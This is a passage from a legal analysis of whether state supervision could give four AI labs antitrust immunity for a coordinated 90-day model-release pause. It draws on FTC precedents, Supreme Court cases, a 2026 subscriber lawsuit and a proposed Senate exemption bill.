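The FTC gave examples of regulators whose supervision had met the standard. Connecticut required truckers to submit financial information with any joint rate increase above 5 per cent, compared their operating expenses with their revenue, held several public hearings and issued written decisions. Pennsylvania's regulators approved special electricity rates after a contested hearing, demanded annual reports, investigated complaints and published their conclusions.

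The method did not have to be elaborate. The FTC had once accepted a scheme in which regulators checked whether truckers' rates fell within a range based on rates they had approved before, suspended those that looked unreasonable and issued written orders. (A court later reversed that decision on other grounds.)

Majoras also wrote that no single one of these measures was necessarily a prerequisite. Kentucky lost because it had taken none of them, which is why she called the case easy. The decision therefore strongly supports the claim that a state must do something to examine the merits, but gives much weaker support to any particular list of steps. The administrative law judge who first heard the case had counted the one-person staff against Kentucky, but the FTC found the evidence on staffing inconclusive and did not rely on it.

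After losing before the judge, the association asked the FTC to wait while Kentucky improved its procedures. The state agency had begun to require some financial reports and written findings. The FTC wanted to see "a tested program" and refused, mainly because the association could not say precisely what information the state would now demand or what criteria it would apply. Majoras acknowledged that the movers were liable partly because their regulator had neglected its job. But she wrote that companies can find out whether a state is supervising them, and if it isn't, they can either press the state to improve or stop fixing prices.

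The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the FTC's decision and adopted its reasoning in *Kentucky Household Goods Carriers Association, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2006). The judges emphasized the absence of hearings, public notice and written decisions. They also thought the state's "lackluster support" for the association counted against immunity. The three-page opinion is unpublished, so later courts do not have to follow it.

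### The 2015 staff guidance

After the Supreme Court's ruling on the North Carolina dental board, other states asked the FTC how to supervise their own licensing boards. FTC staff (2015) answered that October with guidance that lists three things they would look for.

First, the supervisor should have the information it needs to evaluate the board's proposal. Depending on the case, it might collect data, hold hearings, invite public comments, study market conditions or review documents. If the board has already held a suitable hearing and gathered the relevant facts, the supervisor can use that record instead of starting again.

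The supervisor should then assess whether the substance of the proposal meets the standards set by the legislature. Finally, it should issue a written decision that approves, modifies or rejects the proposal and gives reasons. FTC staff valued written decisions because they prove that a review took place and let the state accept responsibility.

#### Two examples that pass

FTC staff illustrated this with a dental board that wants to reserve teeth whitening for dentists, in a state whose policy is to protect health and promote competition. The rule takes effect only if a separate state agency approves it. The agency notifies dentists, other teeth whiteners and the public, and obtains the board's full record. It also gathers:

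- submissions from people outside the board;
- published studies of the health risks, and of the training and equipment that safe whitening requires;
- past and current prices, costs and availability, from dentists and non-dentists, with checks on the figures where appropriate;
- testimony from a public hearing at which officials can question providers, customers and experts.

It then weighs all this against the state's two goals and publishes a reasoned decision.

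This resembles a pacing agreement more closely than the movers cases do, because the dentists offer a safety reason for a rule that would also protect their income. That reason might be sound or a pretext, or the rule might go further than safety requires, so the agency has to look at evidence on both safety and the market.

In the FTC staff's other example of adequate supervision, a board wants to suspend or revoke one person's licence. An official who does not compete in the occupation reviews the board's evidence, adds to it if necessary, decides the merits afresh and issues a written decision. The staff did not require a new public hearing, so even under the demanding view, a lighter review is enough when a decision has little effect on competition.

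#### Six that fail

FTC staff also listed arrangements that would not count as active supervision:

- People who compete in the occupation control the supervising body.
- A state official monitors the board and joins its discussions but cannot reject what it does.
- A state official sits on the board with a full vote, as one of several members, but cannot block a decision alone.
- The attorney general or another official gives the board regular advice.
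- An independent agency has staff, money and the power to veto, but gives proposals only a cursory look before approving them.
- An independent agency approves everything that follows the correct procedure, without reviewing the substance.

A state might try several of these first with AI companies because they take few resources and avoid confrontation. An official could attend the four labs' meetings, or the attorney general's office could comment on their drafts. Either might improve the contract, but it would not help with immunity unless someone in the state government could also reject the contract.

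#### How far the guidance reaches

The guidance is not binding. It gives the views of FTC staff, who can change them, and the FTC reserved the right to rescind it. Its status in 2026 is unconfirmed, so a state should check that it is still in force before relying on it. Withdrawing it would not affect the Supreme Court rulings or the Kentucky decision. The staff also said departing from the guidance does not by itself defeat immunity, and that they were not proposing a single method for every state.

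It also concerns licensing boards controlled by people who work in the occupation, so it applies to agreements between private companies only by analogy. The analogy is fairly good, because the Supreme Court drew the supervision rules for such boards from its cases about private companies. But a licensing board is a state agency with duties under state law, and the four labs have no such status. A court might therefore be less willing to let a supervisor reuse evidence the labs gathered than a board's hearing record. The Kentucky decision does apply directly to private competitors, but it was about prices, which are much easier to audit than the dangers of an AI model.

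### A file for the four labs' contract

If a state agency followed the FTC's approach to the four labs' 90-day pause, its file would contain roughly these documents before it approved anything:

1. **The complete agreement.** This includes the contract, any side agreements and the full test procedure. The labs would first have to define "similar models", because the agency can't review a term that nobody has written.
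2. **The agency's method.** A document, preferably published in advance, would set out the goals in the statute and explain how officials will decide whether an agreement meets them.
3. **Evidence of danger.** The agency would need test results and error rates, and evidence of what a model at the threshold can do that models already on sale cannot. It would also need a record of how it checked the labs' claims.
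4. **Evidence about the market.** This would cover which products the contract is likely to delay, what customers would use instead and what the delay would cost them. It should also show whether any of the four labs would profit from holding back the others.
5. **Reasons for the length and reach of the pause.** The labs would have to explain why they chose 90 days instead of 30, and why three labs should stop because a fourth lab's model reached the score.
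6. **Notice, comments and a hearing transcript.** The agency should hear from business customers, cybersecurity firms and developers outside the contract, including those who think the test measures the wrong thing.
7. **A written decision.** It should deal separately with the threshold, the 90 days and the promise by the other three labs, and approve, change or reject each one with reasons.
8. **A plan for later review.** This would fix a date for looking at the contract again and list the data that the labs must supply by then.

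The FTC never set out such a list for AI agreements, so this list adapts what it asked of movers and dentists. The most important addition is probably the reasons for the pause's length and scope. An agency could have excellent evidence that some models are dangerous and still not know why the labs chose 90 days. If it approved that number without asking, a court could fairly conclude that the labs, rather than the agency, had set it.

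Public hearings would expose sensitive information, a problem that the movers did not have. Detailed results from a cyber-attack test could help attackers. The agency would also need release schedules to estimate the cost of a delay, and competitors should not reveal those to one another. The agency could take this evidence from each lab in private and publish a decision with the sensitive parts removed. But the FTC values notice and comment because outsiders can contradict what the companies claim, and they can't contradict figures they haven't seen. A state would have to decide how much of that scrutiny to give up.

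### Does the FTC ask too much?

The Supreme Court has never required most of this. The four constant requirements in its dental board ruling do not include public notice, hearings, written reasons or numerical estimates. Requiring careful estimates of consumer harm also comes close to judging the quality of the regulator's work, which the Court has said is not the purpose of the inquiry.

The FTC took much of its list from cases in which supervision had succeeded, many of them about utilities whose regulators already held formal rate hearings. Those states' success does not show that a state must hold hearings to win. The FTC also has a stake in the question, since it prosecuted the movers cases and its staff advised legislatures in 2015 to generally leave licensing boards subject to antitrust law.

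Defenders of the demanding view can reply that the FTC mostly held Kentucky to Kentucky's own rules. The legislature had told the agency to find out what movers earned and spent, and the agency did not. Another legislature could write a simpler standard that officials could apply with less evidence. If even that is too much work, the state can return to ordinary competition. Majoras described the choice this way. On this view, immunity requires the effort because a restraint that officials have not tried to understand is still the companies' restraint.

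This reply is convincing about information and merits. Officials can't make the 90-day delay their own policy if they don't know what harm it would prevent or cause. The reply is less convincing about hearings and written reasons, which help to prove that officials made a decision but are not the decision itself, as the FTC conceded. The labs would still be wise to ask for both, because a lawsuit might come years after the approval, when the officials had left their posts, and the labs would have to prove what those officials had considered.

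The numerical estimate of harm to consumers is the hardest part to defend for AI. A regulator of movers can multiply a rate increase by the number of moves. An agency reviewing a pause would have to estimate the value of having a model 90 days sooner, possibly before the model was finished. The FTC asked for numbers only "to the maximum extent practicable", which for an unreleased model may mean only a rough range.

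## The flexible view: enough control to make the restraint the state's own

A state that followed the FTC's approach closely would hold something like a utility rate hearing for each agreement between labs. There is a respectable argument that a state could do much less. In *North Carolina Dental*, the Supreme Court called the supervision inquiry flexible and dependent on context, and said that a supervisor need not take part in an agency's daily operations or micromanage every decision. The state's review has to give "realistic assurance" that private conduct promotes state policy and not merely the private party's interests.

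The U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Ticor* had also said it did not mean to require any particular form of regulation when a state pursues ends other than uniform prices. The four labs could argue that this covers them, since their pause is meant to prevent cyber-attacks. The passage probably helps them little, though, because the Court's example was billboard zoning that a city had imposed itself.

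On the flexible view, an official has to decide that a restraint is good policy, but a federal court should not care much how formally or thoroughly the official made that decision. How much this helps the labs depends on what counts as deciding.

### The First Circuit's test and the *Ticor* dissents

When the Third Circuit first ruled for the title insurers, it used the lightest test, which came from another federal appeals court, the First Circuit, in *New England Motor Rate Bureau v. FTC* (1990). The test required little more than a staffed, funded and legally empowered programme that showed some activity. The Supreme Court accepted that judges might in theory apply it in line with earlier cases, but found it too weak because Wisconsin could pass it.

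Chief Justice William Rehnquist defended the test in dissent. He pointed out that it would still have denied immunity in the wine, liquor and hospital cases, because officials there had no power to review or reject what private parties did. Officials in the title insurance states had that power. He thought that a regulator who received a compulsory filing and raised no objection had approved it. He also thought joint filings had a practical benefit, since a regulator with fewer filings to read can spend more time on each.

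Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's dissent was more concerned with the companies. She imagined a company that does the same thing in two states with identical laws. If officials are diligent in one state and lazy in the other, the company is immune in the first and owes treble damages in the second, even though it doesn't control the officials in either state and may not know how closely they read its filings.

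She also thought the majority's standard could be counterproductive. The majority wanted the state to play "a substantial role" in determining the specifics of the policy, but the more reasonable a company's proposal is, the less there is for the state to do. Suppose the four labs design their pause well and the agency agrees with every term. A plaintiff could then cite the unaltered contract as evidence that the agency had done nothing. Officials shouldn't have to make a needless change, such as replacing 90 days with 85, to prove that they reviewed the agreement.

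Justice Antonin Scalia joined the majority but agreed with the dissenters that its standard would be "a fertile source of uncertainty". He expected private parties to abandon some state programmes because they could not know in advance whether the supervision would be active enough. He accepted this partly because he was sceptical of giving private collusion immunity at all. So the labs can't assume that a judge who finds the standard vague will want to relax it.

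In a footnote that might help them, Rehnquist said it was unclear whether companies must always show that officials took "the necessary steps to determine the specifics", or only in a negative option scheme. A state could avoid that question by requiring an official to approve each agreement before it takes effect. Approval alone would not be enough, because Arizona's director had stamped the title insurers' filings "approved" and the scheme still failed.

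### Who decides, and how carefully

Shortly before *Ticor*, the law professor Elhauge argued in *The Scope of Antitrust Process* (1991) that the case law made more sense if one asked who had controlled the terms of a restraint. Under antitrust law, people who stand to profit from restraining competition are not trusted to do so, but officials are if they have no financial stake and are politically accountable. For Elhauge, officials are accountable if voters elected them or their appointment traces back to someone voters elected. On his account, a restraint is immune when such an official controls its terms and substantively approves them before they take effect.

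This view requires less of a state than the FTC does. Elhauge thought a court should not examine whether the official had an adequate basis for the decision, or whether the industry had "captured" the official, for example through political support. The Supreme Court has also been unwilling to judge immunity by the risk of capture, and called such inquiries "vague and unworkable" in *North Carolina Dental*. A competitor therefore probably couldn't defeat the four labs' immunity by showing that a regulator hoped to work for one of them later. The immunity would be at much greater risk if the official owned shares in one of the labs.

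*Ticor* has since made Elhauge's rule look somewhat too generous. Connecticut's careful 1981 review still did not count as active supervision, for lack of authority and data. The rule remains a good guide to who must decide, but it is less reliable on how much that person must know.

The best precedent for light control is *Hoover v. Ronwin* (1984). A man who had failed a state bar exam sued the committee of practising lawyers who graded it. He claimed they had graded on a curve to limit the number of new competitors. The Supreme Court held that the restraint was really the state supreme court's own, for three reasons that Elhauge sets out:

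- The committee had to file its grading formula with the state court 30 days before the exam.
- The state court had considered and rejected this applicant's challenge to the formula.
- The state court made the final decision on whom to admit.

Elhauge conceded that this reading of the facts may be naive, since there is a strong argument that such committees control admissions in practice and that state courts make little use of their formal power. If the same degree of control were enough for the labs, an agency could approve their contract with little more than a filing, a chance to object and a final signature. But the supervisor in *Hoover* was a state's highest court, and the Supreme Court treats such courts as the state itself when they make rules for lawyers. *Hoover* was also decided before *Patrick* and *Ticor* tightened the requirement for private parties.

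The electricity and trucking regulators whose supervision the FTC has praised did considerably more. Thorough review therefore looks safe, but a state can't tell from their example how much of that work it could leave out.

Elhauge's test also requires more than a disinterested official. He considered a state law that required such an official to fix prices at whatever level most benefited General Motors, on the theory that what is good for General Motors is good for the state. Elhauge would deny immunity because the official, despite having no personal stake, would be doing much the same job as a General Motors employee. An agency required by statute to approve whatever the labs thought best for themselves would have the same defect.

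Official approval must also reflect a decision about the restraint itself. Michigan's regulator had approved a tariff that described Detroit Edison's practice of giving customers free light bulbs, which a plaintiff claimed kept competitors out of the light bulb market. The Supreme Court denied immunity in 1976 because the approval showed only that Michigan was neutral about the practice. Similarly, a state agency's approval of a long contract between labs would do little to protect a clause the agency had not considered.

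### When deference stops being supervision

After *North Carolina Dental*, Texas argued for another light form of supervision. Its medical board, which practising doctors dominate, had adopted a rule in 2010 that doctors could not prescribe drugs to a patient without a physical examination. Teladoc, a remote-consultation company, sued under federal antitrust law. Texas replied that its courts supervised the board, because anyone could ask a state judge to check that the rule was consistent with the statute and not arbitrary. A federal trial judge rejected this argument in 2015. The board appealed but then withdrew the appeal, so no appeals court ruled on the argument.

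Volokh argues in *Antitrust Immunity, State Administrative Law, and the Nature of the State* that Texas was wrong. He had also written a brief in the appeal, for himself and 54 other scholars. The Texas statute told doctors to practise "in an acceptable professional manner", which is so vague that the board could have either allowed video consultations or banned them. A court that defers to the board would uphold either rule as a reasonable reading of the statute, so its ruling would show that the state permitted the ban, but not that any disinterested official wanted it. Volokh calls this kind of review the opposite of active supervision. In his view, review counts only if the reviewer considers the merits afresh and approves the specific restraint as good policy.

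An agency could make the same mistake with the labs. If it asks only whether a 90-day pause is reasonable, it might have to give the same answer for 30 days or 180. The labs would then have chosen the length, and the agency would only have confirmed that it was reasonable. The agency has to decide for itself whether 90 days is right.

Volokh may draw this line a little too strictly. A company whose regulator only specifies a rate of return still makes some choices, and the *Ticor* majority did not question such schemes. By analogy, a state might study the costs of delay, set a maximum length for pauses, and let labs choose anything shorter. No decision that Volokh discusses settles whether that would be enough state control, so labs would take a risk by relying on it.

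Volokh also reads "flexible" to mean that a state can choose among several forms of supervision, not that courts will examine some of them less strictly. A state could require a disinterested official to sign off on each action. Or it could follow a 2016 Georgia law under which the governor reviews licensing boards' actions and can approve or veto them. But a governor can approve actions without real scrutiny as easily as an insurance department can, and Volokh cites a 2019 ruling by a federal trial judge in Georgia as a sign that the governor's review might not be enough.

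Texas wanted a sliding scale, with lighter supervision for boards that are more accountable in other ways. It pointed out that the governor and senate appoint its board members, who also swear oaths and answer to the legislature. Volokh replies that such safeguards might be relevant to whether a body needs supervision, but they do not show that anyone supervised a particular decision. He adds that a sliding scale would make it hard for officials to know whether their system was adequate, because safeguards differ from board to board.

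Even if Texas were right, the argument would not help the labs. An antitrust treatise that Volokh quotes suggests that a public body might need far less supervision than "an entirely private party", and frontier labs are entirely private parties.

### Ride-hail drivers in Seattle, Massachusetts and California

The closest recent attempts to use state-action immunity for a new kind of agreement involve Uber and Lyft drivers. The drivers at issue are independent contractors, so antitrust law treats them as competing businesses, and they risk a price-fixing claim if they bargain jointly over pay.

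Seattle tried first, with a city ordinance that let drivers bargain collectively. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that state-action immunity did not protect the ordinance, as Justia's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Seattle* (2018) reports. Washington State had neither clearly authorised the price fixing nor supervised it. The National Law Review's *Seattle Ordinance Giving Drivers Right to Collectively Bargain Not Preempted by NLRA* quotes the judges as noting that the state "plays no role in supervising or enforcing" the ordinance. So supervision of the four labs by a city such as San Francisco would probably not be enough without a role for California.

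OnLabor's *Ninth Circuit Puts the Brakes on Uber Unionization* presents the ruling as somewhat encouraging, because it implied that states could allow such bargaining if they authorised and supervised it. In November 2024, Massachusetts voters approved Question 3, a ballot measure allowing driver bargaining. California became the second state to allow it in October 2025, when its governor signed AB 1340. According to LexisNexis' *CA's New Rideshare Driver Unionization Law* (2025), the law was part of a deal with a union and the two companies, and the companies received lower insurance requirements in return.

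AB 1340 gives California's Public Employment Relations Board a lot of work. The bill requires bargaining towards a sector-wide agreement and has the board administer the process, according to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *Transportation network company drivers* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed. For example, according to the law firm CDF Labor Law (2025), the companies must send the board a quarterly list of drivers who completed at least 20 rides in the past six months, with their contact details and ride counts. The board then calculates the median number of rides and identifies the active drivers.

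None of this work concerns what drivers are paid, which is the basis of the objection in *Can States Grant Federal Antitrust Immunity?* (Gott, 2025), an opinion article by a lawyer at an antitrust firm. Gott calls the board's role "administrative, not substantive" because the board does not regulate prices or review them for competitive merit. He also notes that the legislature simply declared that the state-action exemption "shall apply". In his view, California has replaced competition with private collusion and called it lawful.

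Gott is right that the declaration adds nothing, since the Supreme Court said in the raisin case that a state cannot confer immunity by declaring conduct lawful. But he goes too far in demanding a review of competitive merit, at least on the flexible view. If California's policy is to raise drivers' incomes, the board can judge an agreement by that goal instead. Somebody in the state government must still judge the pay terms. If the board can only run elections and count drivers, it is much like Oregon's Health Division, which could not overturn a hospital's decision. If it can reject an agreement because the pay is wrong, and actually considers doing so, Gott's objection is much weaker.

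He thinks opponents should sue before any agreement exists. That would make sense if the statute gave the board no power over the terms. If the board does have that power, a court hearing an early lawsuit would have to judge the officials' supervision of the drivers before it could begin. Drafters of an AI statute should therefore write less about immunity and more about what the agency can reject and why.

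### A rulebook for the four labs

The flexible view would accept a system in which officials approve a rulebook for the labs, check periodically that the labs are following it, and can step in at any time.

Before the contract took effect, a state official with no stake in any lab would read it, change whatever seemed wrong and adopt the result. The official would have to find, on the merits, that the test, the score and the 90 days served the state's policy. When a model reached the score, the pause would begin without a new approval. The labs would notify the agency at once, and officials could shorten the pause or release a model from it. A few times a year, officials would check a sample of test results and confirm that the labs had held back only the models the rules covered.

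This arrangement has reasonably good legal support. *North Carolina Dental* does not require daily involvement, and the *Ticor* majority did not question sampling or an infrequent lapse in supervision. A pause of fixed length after a fixed score works much like the fixed markup that the Court was willing to consider in *324 Liquor*, if the state really chose the numbers.

The state would have much less work than under the FTC's approach, because it would not need a public hearing, a numerical estimate of harm to customers or a long written decision. It would still need some record. The treatise that Volokh quotes says a regulated company must show that the agency knew of the practice, considered it with the necessary attention and then approved it. A dated memo in which an official explains why 90 days is better than 30 might be enough, though no court has said so.

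The contract's promise about "similar models" is much harder to fit into this system. In *North Carolina Dental* the Court said the state must review and approve "interstitial policies", meaning the choices private parties make when they fill gaps in the state's policy. If the labs decide among themselves which models are similar, each decision is such a choice, and each keeps a competitor's product off the market. The agency could solve this by defining similarity with something measurable, such as a score on the same test. Otherwise it would have to decide each case itself, and the flexible approach would lose much of its advantage.

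Periodic checks also can't replace the initial decision. If officials approved the rulebook without reviewing it and planned to intervene only if something went wrong, they would be relying on the kind of unused power that failed in Wisconsin. Elhauge would reject this arrangement even if they did later intervene, because customers would already have gone without the model, and many of them would not find it worthwhile to complain. Volokh is a little more lenient. He would accept a review on the merits completed after the restraint had begun, but would let an injured party sue in federal court in the meantime. With a 90-day pause, that lawsuit could begin before the agency's next check.

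## The sceptical view: labs should not rely on state supervision

Labs that relied on state supervision would be staking a great deal of money on the state's work, whether it held full hearings or only wrote a dated memo. A sceptic would advise against this, because most safety cooperation is already legal and state supervision is too uncertain a basis for a binding pause. On this view, labs that want protection for a pause should ask Congress for it. This argument combines points made by different people, most of whom were talking about federal law and did not mention state supervision.

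### What antitrust officials think the law allows

When Amodei called for a waiver in September 2026, current and former heads of the federal antitrust agencies were mostly sceptical, in remarks collected by Mondaq. Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for coordination on safety, and his department is reportedly considering new guidance. Kanter, a former head of the division, said AI firms "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, thought existing laws could deal with dangerous products and added that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books".

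Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's current chairman, was more suspicious of the companies' motives. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that large firms might use both to keep smaller ones out. PYMNTS, a financial news site, reports that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies have raised similar doubts. Ferguson was talking about a federal exemption, but a state scheme would also combine regulation with antitrust immunity.

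OpenAI has acted as though it needs no exemption. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman said the company would not wait for one, and that a day later its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. This is little evidence of what the law allows, since a company can be wrong about that. The industry seems less confident than Altman. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown.

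*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gathers antitrust experts' views on whether competing AI firms need special protection if they agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One suggested that a standard-setting body could handle safety within existing law. Another thought the labs' incentives were so poor that the government should regulate the labs in advance.

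One contributor doubted that existing law is enough and wanted agency guidance, because the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* arguably stops judges and agencies from excusing a restraint of trade on safety grounds. But agency guidance can't overrule the Supreme Court, so it would not remove the problem for an agreement to pause AI development.

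The officials' remarks are therefore most reassuring about warnings and common tests, which were never very risky. Each of the four labs can also decide on its own to withhold a model that reaches a certain score, but without a contract it has no assurance that its rivals will do the same.

#### Why an official's assurance is not enough

Labs that want more certainty about a particular plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the Antitrust Division says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Several of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's contributors liked this option. It is quicker than legislation, and it would make the labs describe exactly what they want to do.

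But such a letter governs only the department's discretion, and a later head of the division might take a different view. As Mondaq points out, a court might find agency guidance persuasive, but private plaintiffs can still sue. These risks, which soon became a practical problem, are the best reply to the claim that the labs can manage with existing law and friendly regulators.

### Four subscribers sue the labs

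On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, the plaintiffs make a single claim under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, that the four companies agreed to slow how fast their models improve (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They want treble damages and an injunction, and hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

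The plaintiffs say the companies made their deal in public, whereas price-fixing plaintiffs usually have to uncover a secret one. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed that the labs needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward.

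The plaintiffs also allege that the companies were talking privately. According to Levine, they point to a July statement in which executives of three of the companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and to a working group that had met regularly since then. They also rely on Lehane's confirmation.

The plaintiffs say they are paying a quality-adjusted overcharge. Subscription prices have not risen, but the plaintiffs say the price covers continuing improvements, so if the companies agree to improve their models more slowly, customers get less for the same money. They concede that the overcharge has not yet shown up in any product, because the alleged agreement is so recent, but argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release.

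The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to slow down for safety. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), they have no objection to one company slowing down for safety, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes them as saying that antitrust law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court took a similar position in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*.

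The case has obvious weaknesses. Publicly praising an essay does not amount to promising to follow it. Altman's specific commitment on 12 September was to give outside evaluators access to OpenAI, which a lab can do alone. Lehane's remark is probably better evidence of an agreement, but the joint work might have covered only tests and warnings. The plaintiffs will also have trouble proving damages from a slowdown that customers haven't yet experienced.

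Even so, the lawsuit shows how a plaintiff can use a lab's caution against it. According to Stan, the plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the companies' decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. The plaintiffs stress that no waiver exists, that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency compelled the conduct.

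In mid-November 2026 the case was still at an early stage. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration. Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reported on 27 October that the plaintiffs opposed this. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let the company separate itself. This ruling, the latest reported, does not decide whether the companies made an agreement or whether such an agreement would be illegal. Levine gives 23 December as the date of the first case conference.

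### What happens if the state did too little

If a state had approved the four labs' 90-day pause, the labs could answer the complaint that no government was involved. But a subscriber could still sue, and would find it easier to prove that the labs had an agreement. The *Buist* plaintiffs have to persuade a court that a series of public statements adds up to an agreement, whereas a subscriber challenging the approved pause could produce the contract that the labs had filed with the agency.

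The labs would then have to prove that the agency had done enough, and they would be liable if it had not. Justice O'Connor complained of this unfairness in *Ticor*.

The court would also rule years after the labs had acted. In Oregon, the hospital began its review of Timothy Patrick in 1981, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that nobody had supervised it. The title insurers stopped using their rating bureaus by 1985 and lost their claim to immunity for Arizona and Connecticut in 1993. In both cases an appeals court had first ruled for the defendants. A lab could therefore receive sound legal advice, win on appeal, and still learn years later that it had never been immune.

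By then the state could not easily fix the problem. Better supervision might protect future pauses, but it would not change the fact that the state had approved an earlier one without real review. The FTC refused to wait while Kentucky improved its procedures, which suggests that an enforcer might not be patient about future pauses either.

#### How the bill could reach one lab

Suppose the labs together have 10 million paying subscribers, and a court finds that one 90-day pause reduced the value of each subscription by $2 a month. (These figures are invented, and a plaintiff would have to prove the real ones.) The loss would be $6 per subscriber, or $60 million in total. The court would triple this to $180 million and add the plaintiffs' legal fees.

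Each lab is liable for the whole sum and can't make the others contribute, so what each lab paid might not match its sales or its share of the blame. Suppose damages were $60 million, which tripled to $180 million, and three labs settled for $10 million each. The court would normally subtract their $30 million from the tripled amount, so the fourth lab could owe $150 million. That lab might have the fewest subscribers, and might have argued for the most thorough state review.

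This gives each lab a reason to settle before the others, even if it has a fairly good defence. It also makes the agreement harder to form, because each lab would risk its rivals settling early.

#### Waiting until after trial to appeal

A trial judge might reject the labs' claim to immunity before trial. The labs would want to appeal immediately, but a party in federal court must usually wait for a final judgment. Some rulings can be appealed earlier because reviewing them later would be pointless. For example, a government official with immunity from suit can often appeal early, because by the time of a later appeal the official would already have gone through the trial.

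Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a defendant can appeal immediately when a trial court denies it state-action immunity. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has let public bodies do so. The Fourth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits have refused, because they regard the doctrine as a defence to liability and not a right to avoid trial. The Eleventh Circuit allowed immediate appeals until 2021, when it changed its position in a case against members of Georgia's dental board. The Supreme Court agreed to decide the question in a dispute between a solar company and an Arizona utility, but the parties settled in 2018 before it ruled.

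The split probably makes little difference to the labs. Even the Fifth Circuit has denied immediate appeals to private companies, and a case in northern California would go to the Ninth Circuit. The trial judge and the appeals court could agree to allow an early appeal, but neither has to. The labs would therefore probably have to hand over internal documents, and perhaps go through a trial, before an appeals court considered whether the state supervised them.

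#### How much of the risk the labs can control

The sceptic's case is strong where the state's review was as light as a one-page memo. The risk is much smaller if the agency gathered evidence, could reject any term and explained its decision. Before starting a pause, the labs could check for gaps in the agency's authority like the one in Connecticut. They could also write the contract so that it takes effect only when the agency has issued a reasoned decision, and lapses if the agency stops reviewing it. The labs could still be sued after taking these steps, but they would depend much less on the diligence of officials they can't control.

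Even perfect supervision could leave labs exposed to claims under state antitrust law, because state-action immunity is a defence to federal antitrust claims. Most states have their own antitrust laws. If a California agency approved an agreement, a customer in New York might still sue under New York law, and the agency's approval would not automatically defeat that claim.

### The Schiff-Banks bill

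A sceptic who accepts that labs may sometimes need to bind one another can point to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a US Senate bill from Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican. It would create a federal exemption for some joint safety agreements without requiring the government to approve them.

The first part of Section 3(a) would let companies exchange information or help one another in response to an AI security risk without notifying anyone. The second part covers agreements to delay or otherwise limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. Before the companies begin such a delay, they must send the head of the Antitrust Division written notice identifying the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

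Both parts apply only to listed risks. These include serious help with chemical, biological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons, major damage to critical infrastructure, and a loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system. AI that improves itself counts if this creates a substantial risk of one of the other harms. Theft of a model by certain foreign countries also counts. The four labs' pause would probably qualify, since its trigger is a test of cyber-attack ability, but a general agreement to slow down because progress feels too fast might not.

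The companies must also act for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing such a risk, which the bill defines to mean that no more than an insubstantial part of the action has another purpose. Section 3(b) also requires a company that receives information or assistance to use it for security and to have reasonable internal controls on other uses.

#### What the labs would still have to prove

Section 3(c) of the U.S. Senate bill puts the burden of proof on the companies. If sued, they would have to show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. A court could therefore still judge the labs' agreement after the fact. If an email showed that one of the four labs supported the pause partly because its next model was late, a jury might have to decide whether that motive was more than insubstantial, and treble damages would depend on the answer.

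The labs would at least be proving their own motives. Their records would show why they agreed to the pause, and they could keep better records if they were worried. Under state supervision, they could have good motives and still lose because an official had not read the file.

Under section 3(d), the information-sharing part does not permit price fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanges of price information. The section does not apply that list to agreements to delay, perhaps deliberately, since a joint refusal to release certain models could look like a boycott. The exclusive-purpose requirement is therefore the main safeguard against labs hiding an ordinary cartel inside a safety pause. The same section preserves private lawsuits over conduct that falls outside the exemption.

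The public would see very little of this, because section 3(e) requires the Justice Department to keep the notices confidential and to use them only to decide on and pursue the injunctions described in section 4. A customer might not know that a pause existed, let alone what risk the labs had cited. Confidentiality protects dangerous technical details but removes the outside scrutiny that the FTC wanted from state proceedings.

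Section 4 lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop an agreement that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not block an injunction if the companies failed to prove good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that their actions were reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. That second ground could cover a pause that gave a hostile country time to overtake American labs. The Attorney General could not use it to stop a pause merely because 90 days was longer than necessary, or because customers lost more than they gained in safety.

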